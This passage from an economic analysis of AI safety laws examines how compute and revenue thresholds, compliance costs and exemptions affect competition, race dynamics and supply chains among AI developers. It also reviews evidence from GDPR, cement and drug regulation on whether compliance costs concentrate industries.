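Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a safety framework takes roughly as much work for a small developer to write as for a large one. Suppose the duties cost $5 million a year and each developer trains one model a year. If a training run costs $14 million, enough for about 10^25 operations at the prices assumed earlier, the duties add 36 percent to that cost. If it costs $1 billion, they add half a percent.

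A company enters a market only if it expects to earn back its fixed costs. In a standard textbook model, customers spend a total of S, and n identical firms compete by choosing how much to sell. Each firm earns S/n² before fixed costs. The n is squared because an extra competitor both takes some of the sales and pushes down the price. Firms keep entering until one more could not cover its fixed costs, F, so the number of firms is √(S/F), rounded down. Here are two invented markets:

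| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' total spending | $1.47 billion | $105 billion |
| Training cost per firm | $14 million | $1 billion |
| Number of firms without the duties | 10 | 10 |
| Number of firms with $5 million of duties each | 8 | 10 |

The duties remove a fifth of the competitors in the first market, the one for small models, and none in the second. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. In the first market, the index rises from 1,000 to 1,250.

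This is the usual argument for exempting small firms. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, adds that regulating larger firms generally brings greater benefits, so covering a small firm costs nearly as much and achieves less. This argument is less convincing for AI because a small company's model might help someone build a weapon. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, warns that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm, partly because the exemption shifts harmful activity to them. For example, customers who want a model with fewer restrictions might move to an exempt developer.

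Exempting firms below a threshold gives them an advantage and leaves the heaviest burden, relative to spending, on those just above it. With a threshold at 10^25 operations, a developer spending $13.9 million on training pays nothing for compliance, while developers spending $14.1 million and $1 billion each pay $5 million. American companies in general show a similar pattern. Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* found that the share of wages spent on compliance work is about 47 percent higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms. According to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* (2024), medium-sized firms also bear a compliance burden 18 percent greater than that of large firms. Possible reasons include fixed costs, tiered rules and uneven enforcement.

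If the duties impose a purely fixed cost, exempt firms gain when covered rivals leave the market or decide not to enter it. They get no immediate price advantage, because a fixed cost adds nothing to the cost of serving one more customer and so gives covered firms that stay in the market no reason to raise their prices. If the duties also raise the cost of each sale, for instance by requiring developers to monitor how customers use a model, exempt firms can undercut covered ones immediately.

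### The incentive to stay below a threshold

A developer near the threshold can avoid the duties by training a slightly smaller model. It will cross the threshold only if the extra profit from the larger model exceeds the cost of complying.

A simple model shows how many developers would hold back. Let x be a model's training compute as a multiple of the threshold, and k the cost of training a model exactly at the threshold. Suppose each doubling of compute adds the same amount of revenue, so that revenue is a × ln x plus a constant, while the cost of training is k × x. Profit is highest where a/x = k. If x* is the size the developer would choose without the law, then a = k × x*. The profit it gives up by training at the threshold instead is:

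G = k × (x* ln x* − x* + 1)

The developer crosses the threshold if G exceeds F, the cost of the duties. Otherwise it trains the largest model the law exempts. The table shows which models would no longer be trained, with k set at $14 million for the EU's threshold and $140 million for California's.

| Cost of duties per model | Range missing above 10^25 | Range missing above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
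| $100,000 | Up to 1.12 × 10^25 | Up to 1.04 × 10^26 |
| $1 million | Up to 1.40 × 10^25 | Up to 1.12 × 10^26 |
| $5 million | Up to 1.96 × 10^25 | Up to 1.28 × 10^26 |
| $50 million | Up to 4.7 × 10^25 | Up to 1.96 × 10^26 |

Developers who would have trained models in the missing range above the threshold all train just below it instead, so models bunch there. Economists have found such bunching below size thresholds in other industries, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition*.

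Even cheap duties have some effect, because a developer loses very little by moving slightly away from its ideal model size. If that size is 10 percent above California's threshold, shrinking the model to the threshold costs the developer only about $700,000 in profit. For small changes, the range of sizes just above the threshold that developers avoid widens with the square root of the duties' cost. Cutting that cost fifty-fold, from $5 million to $100,000, therefore makes the range only about seven times narrower.

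The incentive disappears when larger models are much more profitable. A developer whose ideal model takes 10^27 operations would give up about $2 billion by stopping at 10^26, far more than the $5 million it would save by avoiding the duties. In this economic model, a threshold distorts the choices of developers close to it but not those of the leaders. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that using compute or cost thresholds for light duties such as registration has little downside, but calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before governments restrict how developers may release models.

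A revenue threshold creates the same kind of incentive. If a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it needs $25 million of extra revenue to pay for $5 million of duties. It would earn more profit by stopping at the $500 million threshold than by ending the year between $500 million and $525 million. But a company whose revenue doubles every year grows by 5 percent in less than a month, and would lose far more by holding back than it would save.

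Developers can also cross the threshold and disobey the law. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) analyses a law that penalises developers whose models are less open than required. If the penalty is below a critical level, the developer keeps its model closed and pays. The law matters only when it makes a developer meet the required level of openness when it otherwise wouldn't. By the same reasoning, a developer that cared only about this year's profit would rather pay one $1 million fine under SB 53 than spend $5 million on compliance. Repeated violations, lost customers and the threat of a stricter law make disobeying more expensive than the single fine.

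Bunching below a threshold can sometimes benefit society. Kaplow finds that firms' incentive to shrink below a threshold can be too weak as well as too strong. A smaller model may be less dangerous, and society gains if the harm avoided is worth more than the lost profit. But if the developer makes up the difference in capability with inference compute or distillation, the public gets an equally capable model without the safety duties. Kaplow also finds that higher regulatory costs do not always justify a higher threshold. One reason could be that costlier duties push more activity into exempt firms.

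### When established firms gain from a rule

Critics of AI safety laws often suspect that large developers support them in order to hold back smaller rivals. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out when such a strategy is profitable. In its model, one dominant firm sets the price, and many small rivals each expand until their marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, equals that price. The dominant firm supplies the remaining demand.

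If a rule raises the rivals' marginal cost, they sell less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It gains if this price increase exceeds the increase in its own average cost. Unlike a price war, the strategy requires no early losses and works even if no rival leaves the market. The condition can be written as:

(rise in rivals' marginal cost) / (rise in own average cost) > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × η)

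Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and η is the percentage by which the small rivals expand their output in response to the same rise. With a share of 60 percent, ε = 1 and η = 2, the rule must raise the rivals' costs by 2.25 times as much as the dominant firm's. If customers are less sensitive to price, with ε = 0.2, a factor of 1.25 is enough. Salop and Scheffman mention product standards and other government regulations as ways to raise rivals' costs.

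Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that earlier theory concentrated on variable costs. Fixed duties, such as writing a safety framework, do not raise marginal cost, so they help an established firm mainly by removing competitors. In the invented market for small models, each of the ten original firms earns $0.7 million after fixed costs. If the duties cost each firm $5 million, two firms leave and the remaining eight each earn $4 million, so the survivors gain even though the rule also binds them. In the market for large models, no firm leaves and each earns $5 million less.

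The result depends heavily on how many firms leave. Duties of $4 million would drive only one firm out of the market for small models, and the other nine would each earn $0.15 million, less than before. An established firm therefore gains only if the rule reduces competition enough to offset its own compliance costs. Exempting small developers makes this less likely, because the duties then fall on the established firm but not on the entrants it wants to keep out. A developer trying to use regulation to exclude rivals should want a low threshold with few exemptions, or one set just low enough to cover its closest rivals.

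Salop and Scheffman count customers' welfare and firms' profits but not harm to other people. A safety rule could raise prices, help an established firm and still be worthwhile if it prevented a serious accident.

### Regulatory capture

In 1971, Stigler argued more broadly in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves the industry's interests. Others later called this regulatory capture, a phrase Stigler did not use, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

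In Stigler's account, established firms want the state to control entry because new entrants would share in any cash subsidy. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be tighter where rail journeys were short and trucks competed most directly with railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

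None of the AI laws described earlier limits the number of developers or requires a licence to train a model, so they are much weaker barriers to entry than those in Stigler's examples. Stigler did expect something like their exemptions for small firms, because he argued that small firms have more political influence than their market share would give them. When the US government allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas covering 11.4 percent of their daily needs, and the largest 3.8 percent. Start-ups and their investors lobby too, so a small-firm exemption is poor evidence against capture.

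Later economists have softened Stigler's claim. A ProMarket article lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of his paper. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's less absolute view that a rule with real health or safety benefits can still favour large firms. For example, established companies can bear the high cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can.

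A company may support a rule for reasons other than capture. It might believe that the danger is real. It might already take the required precautions, so that the rule costs it little and mostly affects careless rivals. Or it might be willing to take more precautions only if its competitors must do the same. Capture theory predicts support for rules that burden entrants more heavily, whereas a company that wants its main competitors to take more precautions should accept an exemption for firms too small to threaten it. The exemptions a company fights for are therefore better evidence of its motives than its support for the law.

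### Racing and undercutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can make developers take fewer precautions than any of them would like. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures the hostility between teams. A disaster is worth nothing to anyone.

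If no team knows anybody's ability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit of safety it cuts. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(e × n), or 1 if that is greater than 1.

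Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, these give the following chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

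More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

Removing small developers through high compliance costs would probably not improve safety, although the table might suggest it would. Small developers are unlikely to be close to winning such a race. When teams know everyone's ability, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, so removing a team further behind would not affect it.

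The calculations below extend Armstrong and colleagues' model, which does not include regulation, by adding a safety threshold. They assume two teams that don't know their abilities, with μ = 1 and e = 1, and a legal minimum safety level of 0.8. They compare a law that covers both teams with one that exempts one of them.

| | No law | Both teams covered | One team exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety levels | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 (covered) and 0.69 (exempt) |
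| Chance of winning | 50% each | 50% each | 39% (covered) and 61% (exempt) |
| Chance of disaster | 50% | 20% | 27% |
| Expected payoff | 0.25 each | 0.40 each | 0.31 (covered) and 0.42 (exempt) |

When the law covers both teams, neither falls behind by being careful, and both are better off than without the law. If one team is exempt, it takes fewer precautions than the other and wins more often. It is still more careful than it would be without the law, because its rival has slowed down and it can win while taking less risk. Even the covered team is better off than without the law.

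For AI thresholds, this suggests that rules for the leading developers could reduce dangerous competition among them even if smaller firms are exempt. That inference depends on the law requiring actual precautions. A law that mainly requires developers to publish their own safety plans, as SB 53 does, may not stop them from undercutting each other on safety, since a developer can write a weaker plan. The calculation also assumes that the number of competitors stays the same.

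Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) show in *Safety vs. Performance* that an exemption can attract new competitors. In their analysis, an established company and an entrant each train a model on a mix of performance and safety examples. The established company must meet a stricter safety standard to protect its reputation, so it gives up some performance. The entrant can therefore match its performance with less data.

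An entrant with no safety standard needs only a finite amount of data, even if the established company has an unlimited amount. If both have finite data, the entrant's requirement grows over one range as the 0.75 power of the established company's data, so a tenfold increase in the established company's data raises the requirement only 5.6-fold. Above that range, the requirement stops growing. If the entrant has a weaker safety standard than the established company, halving the difference between the two standards raises the data it needs roughly 8-fold, and by more as the standards converge.

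Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that stricter scrutiny of dominant companies encourages competition but also leads to "a race to the bottom for safety" among smaller ones. They mention laws that focus on models trained with more resources as one source of this uneven scrutiny, so their economic model applies fairly well to compute thresholds. But it assumes that safety training makes an AI model perform worse and that every customer chooses the best performer. A duty to report incidents does not affect performance, so exempting entrants from it would give them a much smaller advantage than exempting them from a duty to make models refuse dangerous requests.

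### Developers and the firms that build on their models

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari examine two companies that work on the same product instead of competing. In the simplest version of the model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), events happen in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer of a general-purpose model, for a specialist that adapts it, or for both.
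2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to some level of safety.
4. The specialist adds more safety if it wishes, and they sell the product.

Revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each extra unit costs more than the last. If either company walks away, both earn nothing. In the table, the companies split the revenue equally. The minimums in the second and last rows come from the paper's examples, and the profits follow from its formulas.

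| Rule | Safety from the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so if the developer does less, the final product is less safe and both lose revenue. A minimum of 0.49 on the specialist alone removes the developer's incentive to contribute, because the specialist must make up the difference even if the developer contributes nothing. Safety falls slightly below its unregulated level, and the specialist pays for all of it.

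If the companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist lowers final safety, by up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by contributing. A minimum above 0.5 cannot lower safety like this, because safety is already 0.5 without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that however the companies share the revenue, some weak minimum will backfire.

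Regulation that binds both companies can benefit everyone. In the last row, final safety doubles and both companies' profits rise by a third. A promise alone could not achieve this, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would save money by adding less safety than it had agreed to. Regulation makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some firms openly ask for regulation, which gives the reply to capture theory a formal basis.

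Compute thresholds mostly put duties on the developer of the general-purpose model, so they resemble the third row more than the second. In that row, safety rises, but the developer is worse off and the specialist gains. The dangerous arrangement could arise in Europe if a company took a model trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations and trained it further, past the threshold. That company would then have the stricter duties, and the original developer would not. This is an inference, because Laufer and colleagues model required safety levels, not compute thresholds. Their result also does not show what happens between a large developer and a small rival, because the two companies in their model do not compete.

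*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that weak rules do not backfire in a similar supply chain with several competing specialists. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simple cost function and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The formulas suggest a more specific reason, which is that Tsoy's specialists aim for a total level of safety and make up whatever the developer leaves undone, even without a rule. A minimum below that total changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety. Whether a weak rule backfires therefore depends on whether firms that build on a model already compensate for its weaknesses.

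Competition among specialists generally makes each of them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because having fewer accidents than a rival wins customers. The developer may invest too little, since it bears the whole cost but must share the benefit. Adding specialists lowers total safety in a small market and raises it in a large one. Each specialist earns less and so has less reason to invest, but the developer's investment benefits more firms. Very strict rules may make the developer leave.

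*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) considers a similar supply chain, in which specialists pay a developer for computing power and adapt its model with their own data. But Tsoy's model and that of Laufer and colleagues both lack the central feature of a compute threshold, which is that it covers one developer and exempts a direct competitor.

### Assumptions and missing measurements

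The economic models differ mainly in whether they assume that safety helps or hurts a company commercially. Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions slow a team down, and Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that they make an AI model perform worse. Under either assumption, exempt firms can win by doing less to make their models safe. Laufer and colleagues assume that customers pay for safety, and Tsoy assumes that accidents are expensive for the firms that use the AI model. In those cases, an exempt developer that neglects safety loses business.

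Each assumption may be true of a different kind of harm. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice hurts the company using it, so the market encourages some care. A chatbot that helps a stranger make a weapon may cost its developer nothing until a disaster happens, and the damage could then exceed the company's assets. Tsoy's model explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which California's law is meant to address. The race model includes them but assumes a single winner, whereas several companies now sell competing AI models and release new ones every few months.

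Data on customers' choices would help to settle this. If customers move to exempt developers when covered ones add restrictions, the economic models of undercutting are closer to the truth. If customers leave developers after serious incidents, the market already provides part of the incentive to invest in safety. Researchers would also need to know how much compute and staff time each developer devotes to safety, and whether those amounts change after it or a rival crosses a threshold. If they rose at covered firms and fell at exempt ones, that would suggest undercutting.

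The most useful figures for estimating effects on entry are the yearly cost of compliance and the share of it that is fixed. A duty that costs $100,000 would barely affect the markets in the earlier examples, while one that costs $5 million could drive several small firms out of them.

Bunching would be hard to detect because there are few models to count. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies 17 new models above 10^26 operations in 2026. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale up to 10^27, duties costing $5 million would remove about two of them from the range just above the threshold. Public compute estimates are often wrong by a factor of three, an error much larger than the width of that range. Detecting the effect would take several years of accurate figures from developers, including for models below the threshold, which the law does not require them to report.

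## Past regulations: did compliance costs concentrate industries?

AI safety laws are too new, and cover too few models, to show much about their effect on competition. But economists have studied whether the cost of complying with older regulations drove out small firms or stopped new ones from starting. Much of the recent evidence concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how firms collect and use personal data. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It applies to firms of any size, anywhere in the world, that handle the data of people in the EU. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger.

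### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites rely on outside companies, called vendors, to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors when it loads the page, so researchers can record which ones a site uses. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg scanned more than 27,000 popular websites once just before the GDPR deadline and 13 times over the rest of 2018. They used a connection that made the browser appear to be in France.

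One week after the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by about 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three-quarters of the drop came within a few days of the deadline. By the end of the year the average was back to its old level.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) used earlier, which is the sum of squared market shares. Suppose four vendors have 100 contracts with websites, split 50, 30, 10 and 10. The index is 2,500 + 900 + 100 + 100, or 3,600. If every vendor loses 15 percent of its contracts, the shares and the index stay the same. But if all 15 lost contracts come from the two small vendors, leaving them with 3 and 2, the large vendors' shares rise to 59 and 35 percent without either gaining a customer, and the index rises to about 4,720.

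Something similar happened after the GDPR. The index for all vendors rose from 146 to 171, or about 17 percent, in the first week. Its level is so low because it treats vendors of every kind as one market. The individual categories were more concentrated to begin with:

| Type of vendor | Change in vendors per site, 1 week | Change by end of 2018 | HHI before | Change in HHI, 1 week | Change by end of 2018 |
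|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14% | 0% | 146 | +17% | +1% |
| Advertising | −24% | −6% | 348 | +25% | +6% |
| Hosting | −10% | +5% | 1,892 | +2% | −2% |
| Audience measurement | −11% | −2% | 4,116 | +6% | 0% |
| Social media | −12% | −3% | 4,251 | +4% | −4% |

Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Among all other companies' vendors, the index fell by 6 percent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time.

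The study measures which vendors websites chose, not which vendors closed, so the mechanism differs from fixed costs driving small firms out of business. Websites are responsible for the personal data they share, and may have thought large vendors were legally safer or just better. The sites that cut their use of vendors most had some European visitors, but not many. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue, so these sites risked a large penalty to serve a small part of their audience.

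The first-week figures are the most reliable. The study had no comparison group, since websites outside Europe also changed their behaviour, and only one scan from before the deadline. Vendor use had grown by 6 percent in the previous year, so without the GDPR it might have been slightly higher by the end of 2018. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The rebound may therefore show how firms respond to an unenforced rule, and is weak evidence that competition recovers by itself. Concentration lasted longest in advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most.

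### Mobile apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect. In the second quarter of 2018, 600,000 left, compared with about 100,000 in a normal quarter. These apps had only about 3 percent of total usage, so losing them barely changed market shares.

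The fall in the number of new apps could do more damage. Entry dropped by 47 percent, and Janßen and colleagues argue that developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. Before the GDPR, about 200,000 apps entered each quarter, and around 5 percent of them, or 10,000, reached 100,000 installations within a year. The number of successful apps would have stayed at 10,000 if the regulation had deterred only apps that would have failed, and fallen to about 5,300 if it had deterred apps at random. It actually fell by 40 percent, to 6,000, which is much closer to the random case. Assuming the missing apps were a random selection, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually fall by about a third.

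Privacy researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) reply that Google removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then began its first large removal of outdated apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop.

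Much of the evidence on app exits is consistent with either the GDPR or Google's own clean-up of its store being the cause. Janßen and colleagues found that the departing apps had received few updates and were more likely to ask for sensitive data. But Google was removing outdated apps and apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. In the year after the GDPR, 42 percent of apps from EU developers left the store, compared with 38 to 50 percent of apps from six distant countries, including Japan and India. Janßen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would have produced the same pattern.

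The evidence on entry is stronger, because the number of new apps also fell by half in Apple's store, where Google's policies had no effect. That decline began before the deadline, and Janßen and colleagues attribute the early start to developers planning ahead. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The GDPR probably reduced entry, but the claim that it removed a third of all apps is doubtful.

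### Investment in start-ups

New firms often need outside investment before they can compete, so a regulation can also affect competition through its effect on investors. Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. If deals in both places had slowed equally, the cause would probably have been something other than the GDPR.

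Monthly venture deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the US after the GDPR took effect, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary of the study from the journal's publisher. The relative drop was 31 percent for ventures that depend heavily on data and 30.3 percent for those up to three years old. The drop was largest in the first six months. Possible reasons include the cost of compliance and uncertainty about what regulators would accept.

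The comparison with the US could bias this estimate in either direction. American ventures with European customers must obey the GDPR too, which would make the measured effect too small. But if an investor moves a deal from Europe to the US, Europe loses one and the US gains one, so the gap grows by two although the total is unchanged.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, measure how the gap between data-heavy and other industries changed in Europe and subtract the corresponding change in the US. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups alike, such as a weak economy. By this measure, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2 percent in data-heavy European industries. American investors also led fewer rounds, and the lead investors in completed rounds tended to be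 closer to the start-up. This suggests that the GDPR made distant ventures harder to evaluate.

Neither study measured market shares. Fewer funded start-ups could mean fewer competitors later, but both data sets end in 2019, too early to show that.

### Cement

The clearest case of a regulation raising the cost of entry comes from the American cement industry. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied cement makers before and after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Cement is expensive to transport, so plants compete regionally, and a typical regional market has four firms. The amendments required plants with significant emissions to obtain operating permits and made new plants go through an additional environmental certification. Industry sources estimated that the certification cost $5 million to $10 million.

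Regulators took 12 years to set final limits for the newly covered pollutants, so the amendments hardly changed the cost of running a plant during the period Ryan studied. They mainly affected firms that wanted to build new plants.

Ryan inferred the full cost of entry from firms' behaviour. If firms could expect a new plant to earn $200 million over its lifetime and still rarely built one, entry must usually have cost more than that. Firms entered 15 times in the decade before 1990 and 4 times in the years after. Ryan combined these decisions with estimates of expected profit and calculated that the average cost of entry rose 22 percent, from about $183 million to $223 million. The increase was at least four times the industry's estimate of the certification cost.

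Ryan then simulated a market that starts with two established firms and has room for two more. With the higher cost of entry, four firms were active in 78 of 200 periods, down from 132 at the earlier cost. The price of cement rose by about $1.44 per ton, or roughly 2 percent. Over time, customers lost $63 million, while the largest established firm gained $33 million from weaker competition, which was far more than its permit cost.

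The net loss was $30 million in one market, or about $810 million across the country's 27 markets. A conventional engineering estimate, which adds up the cost of permits and equipment, would have been at least $300 million too low and would have shown established firms losing money, when the large ones actually gained. Ryan's upper estimate of $3.2 billion is less useful because it assumes the whole industry had to start from nothing.

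These figures are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the rise in entry costs runs from about $2 million to $85 million, and the interval for the national loss includes zero. The result also depends on attributing the drop in entry after 1990 to the amendments. Demand for cement grew over the 1990s, which should have attracted new plants, so the drop is some evidence that the amendments deterred entry. But with only 19 entries, a few decisions made for other reasons could change the estimate a lot.

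### New drugs after 1962

In 1962 the US Congress amended drug law to require manufacturers to prove that a new drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman compared the number of new drugs before and after the change. The number based on a new compound held steady at an average of 42 a year in 1951–1962, then fell abruptly to 16 a year in 1963–1970. The number of other new drugs, such as new combinations of existing compounds, fell from 298 a year to 94.

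The cost of developing a drug also rose 10- to 20-fold from the early 1960s, reaching $24 million by 1976, according to a 1985 article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Peltzman concluded that consumers lost much more from the slowdown in new drugs than they gained from the regulation.

The conclusion was controversial. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in the *Journal of Political Economy*. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's site describes an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policy experts for this and similar studies. According to the essay, a basic difficulty is that nobody knows a drug's risks and benefits precisely, and people disagree about how to weigh them.

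Counting drugs is also a limited way to judge the law. Congress wanted to keep ineffective drugs off the market, so part of the drop was intended. And a dozen years of data are little help in estimating the value of preventing a disaster that might happen once in several decades.

Peltzman's counts do not show which companies were harmed. Trebbi and Zhang cite a 1990 study by Thomas that found large negative effects on small drug firms. The fixed cost of drug trials would explain this.

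Lower barriers seem to have the opposite effect. *Peltzman Revisited* examines the 2017 changes to US rules for generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Easier copying also weakened the incentive to invent new drugs, but the study estimates that consumers gained more from competition than they lost from reduced innovation.

### Which American firms spend most on compliance

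Case studies may give a distorted picture if researchers choose regulations with dramatic effects. Trebbi and Zhang instead estimated what American firms spend complying with all regulations combined. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the ratings with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces for 2002–2014.

The average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance by the narrowest definition and 3.33 percent by the broadest, which includes taxes. By the narrow measure, the share was about 1.1 percent at the smallest firms, 1.67 percent at firms with around 500 employees, and 1.4 percent at the largest. At a salary of $60,000 a year, that is roughly $660, $1,000 and $850 per worker. If compliance costs were all fixed, the share would be highest at the smallest firms.

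The burden probably falls on middle-sized firms because many American rules exempt firms below a certain size. But small firms might also spend less because inspectors rarely visit them. To separate the two explanations, Trebbi and Zhang identified tasks on which firms spend more when agencies add requirements, and others on which they spend more when agencies hire enforcement staff. Tasks tied to requirements accounted for 97 percent of the difference in spending between the smallest firms and those with 500 employees. Spending on tasks tied to enforcement hardly varied with firm size.

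Above 500 employees, economies of scale dominate because large firms can afford specialists who do compliance work more efficiently. The share of compliance spending that goes to these specialists is almost three times as high at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50.

The study covers only existing firms, so it misses entrepreneurs whom the rules discouraged from starting a company. It also leaves out the one-time cost of setting up a compliance system, the fees of outside lawyers and accountants, and the profits firms forgo. Trebbi and Zhang name Ryan's cement study as a case where such omissions matter greatly. Their results therefore show that exemptions reduce the cost of running a small firm, but not that regulation leaves entry unharmed.

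*Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure* (Kalmenovitz and Koijen, 2023) found that federal paperwork leads companies to invest less, hire fewer people and lobby more. The effects were particularly strong at firms short of funds.

### What concentration figures leave out

In Johnson and colleagues' data, the hosting and social media markets were slightly less concentrated at the end of 2018 than before the GDPR. The regulation also created business for privacy-compliance vendors. The number of these vendors per website more than doubled, although very few sites used them.

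Regulation could also help an industry by making customers trust it more, but the evidence for this is thin. Janßen and colleagues cite two studies in which the GDPR reduced the number of customers whose data firms could use but raised the value of the remaining ones enough to offset the loss. The Oxford researchers note that app downloads rose by about 16 percent between late 2017 and late 2018. This is evidence against a collapse in the app market, but growing smartphone use could explain the rise without any change in trust.

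The larger omission is the benefit each regulation was meant to bring. The HHI can rise by the same amount whether the firms that left were careful or reckless. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50 percent before the GDPR to about 44 percent afterwards, although part of the decline continued an earlier trend. Janßen and colleagues' estimate of consumers' losses excludes privacy gains that users do not notice. Ryan's estimate excludes the benefits of cleaner air, and Ryan points out that selling less cement also means less pollution.

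*Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2012) later examined carbon rules for the same industry and ways to limit their side effects, including subsidies that offset part of the compliance cost and a border tax on emissions from imported cement. The border tax addresses the risk that business may move to competitors the rules do not cover. Exempting some AI developers could create the same risk.

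### How far these cases apply to AI

Most of these regulations applied to small firms as well as large ones, and the cement rules were hardest on newcomers. The main AI thresholds exempt small developers, so the older cases are poor guides to how the thresholds will affect them. The cases are more informative about laws without such exemptions.

| Past regulation | How it treated small or new firms | Closest counterpart in AI |
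|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Covered firms of every size | The EU's lighter duties for models above 10^23 operations |
| Clean Air Act amendments | Added a certification that existing plants did not need | None of the main AI laws |
| 1962 drug amendments | Required proof for every new drug, whoever made it | Approval before release, which the main AI laws do not require |
| US regulation in general | Exempted small firms from many rules | California's SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois |

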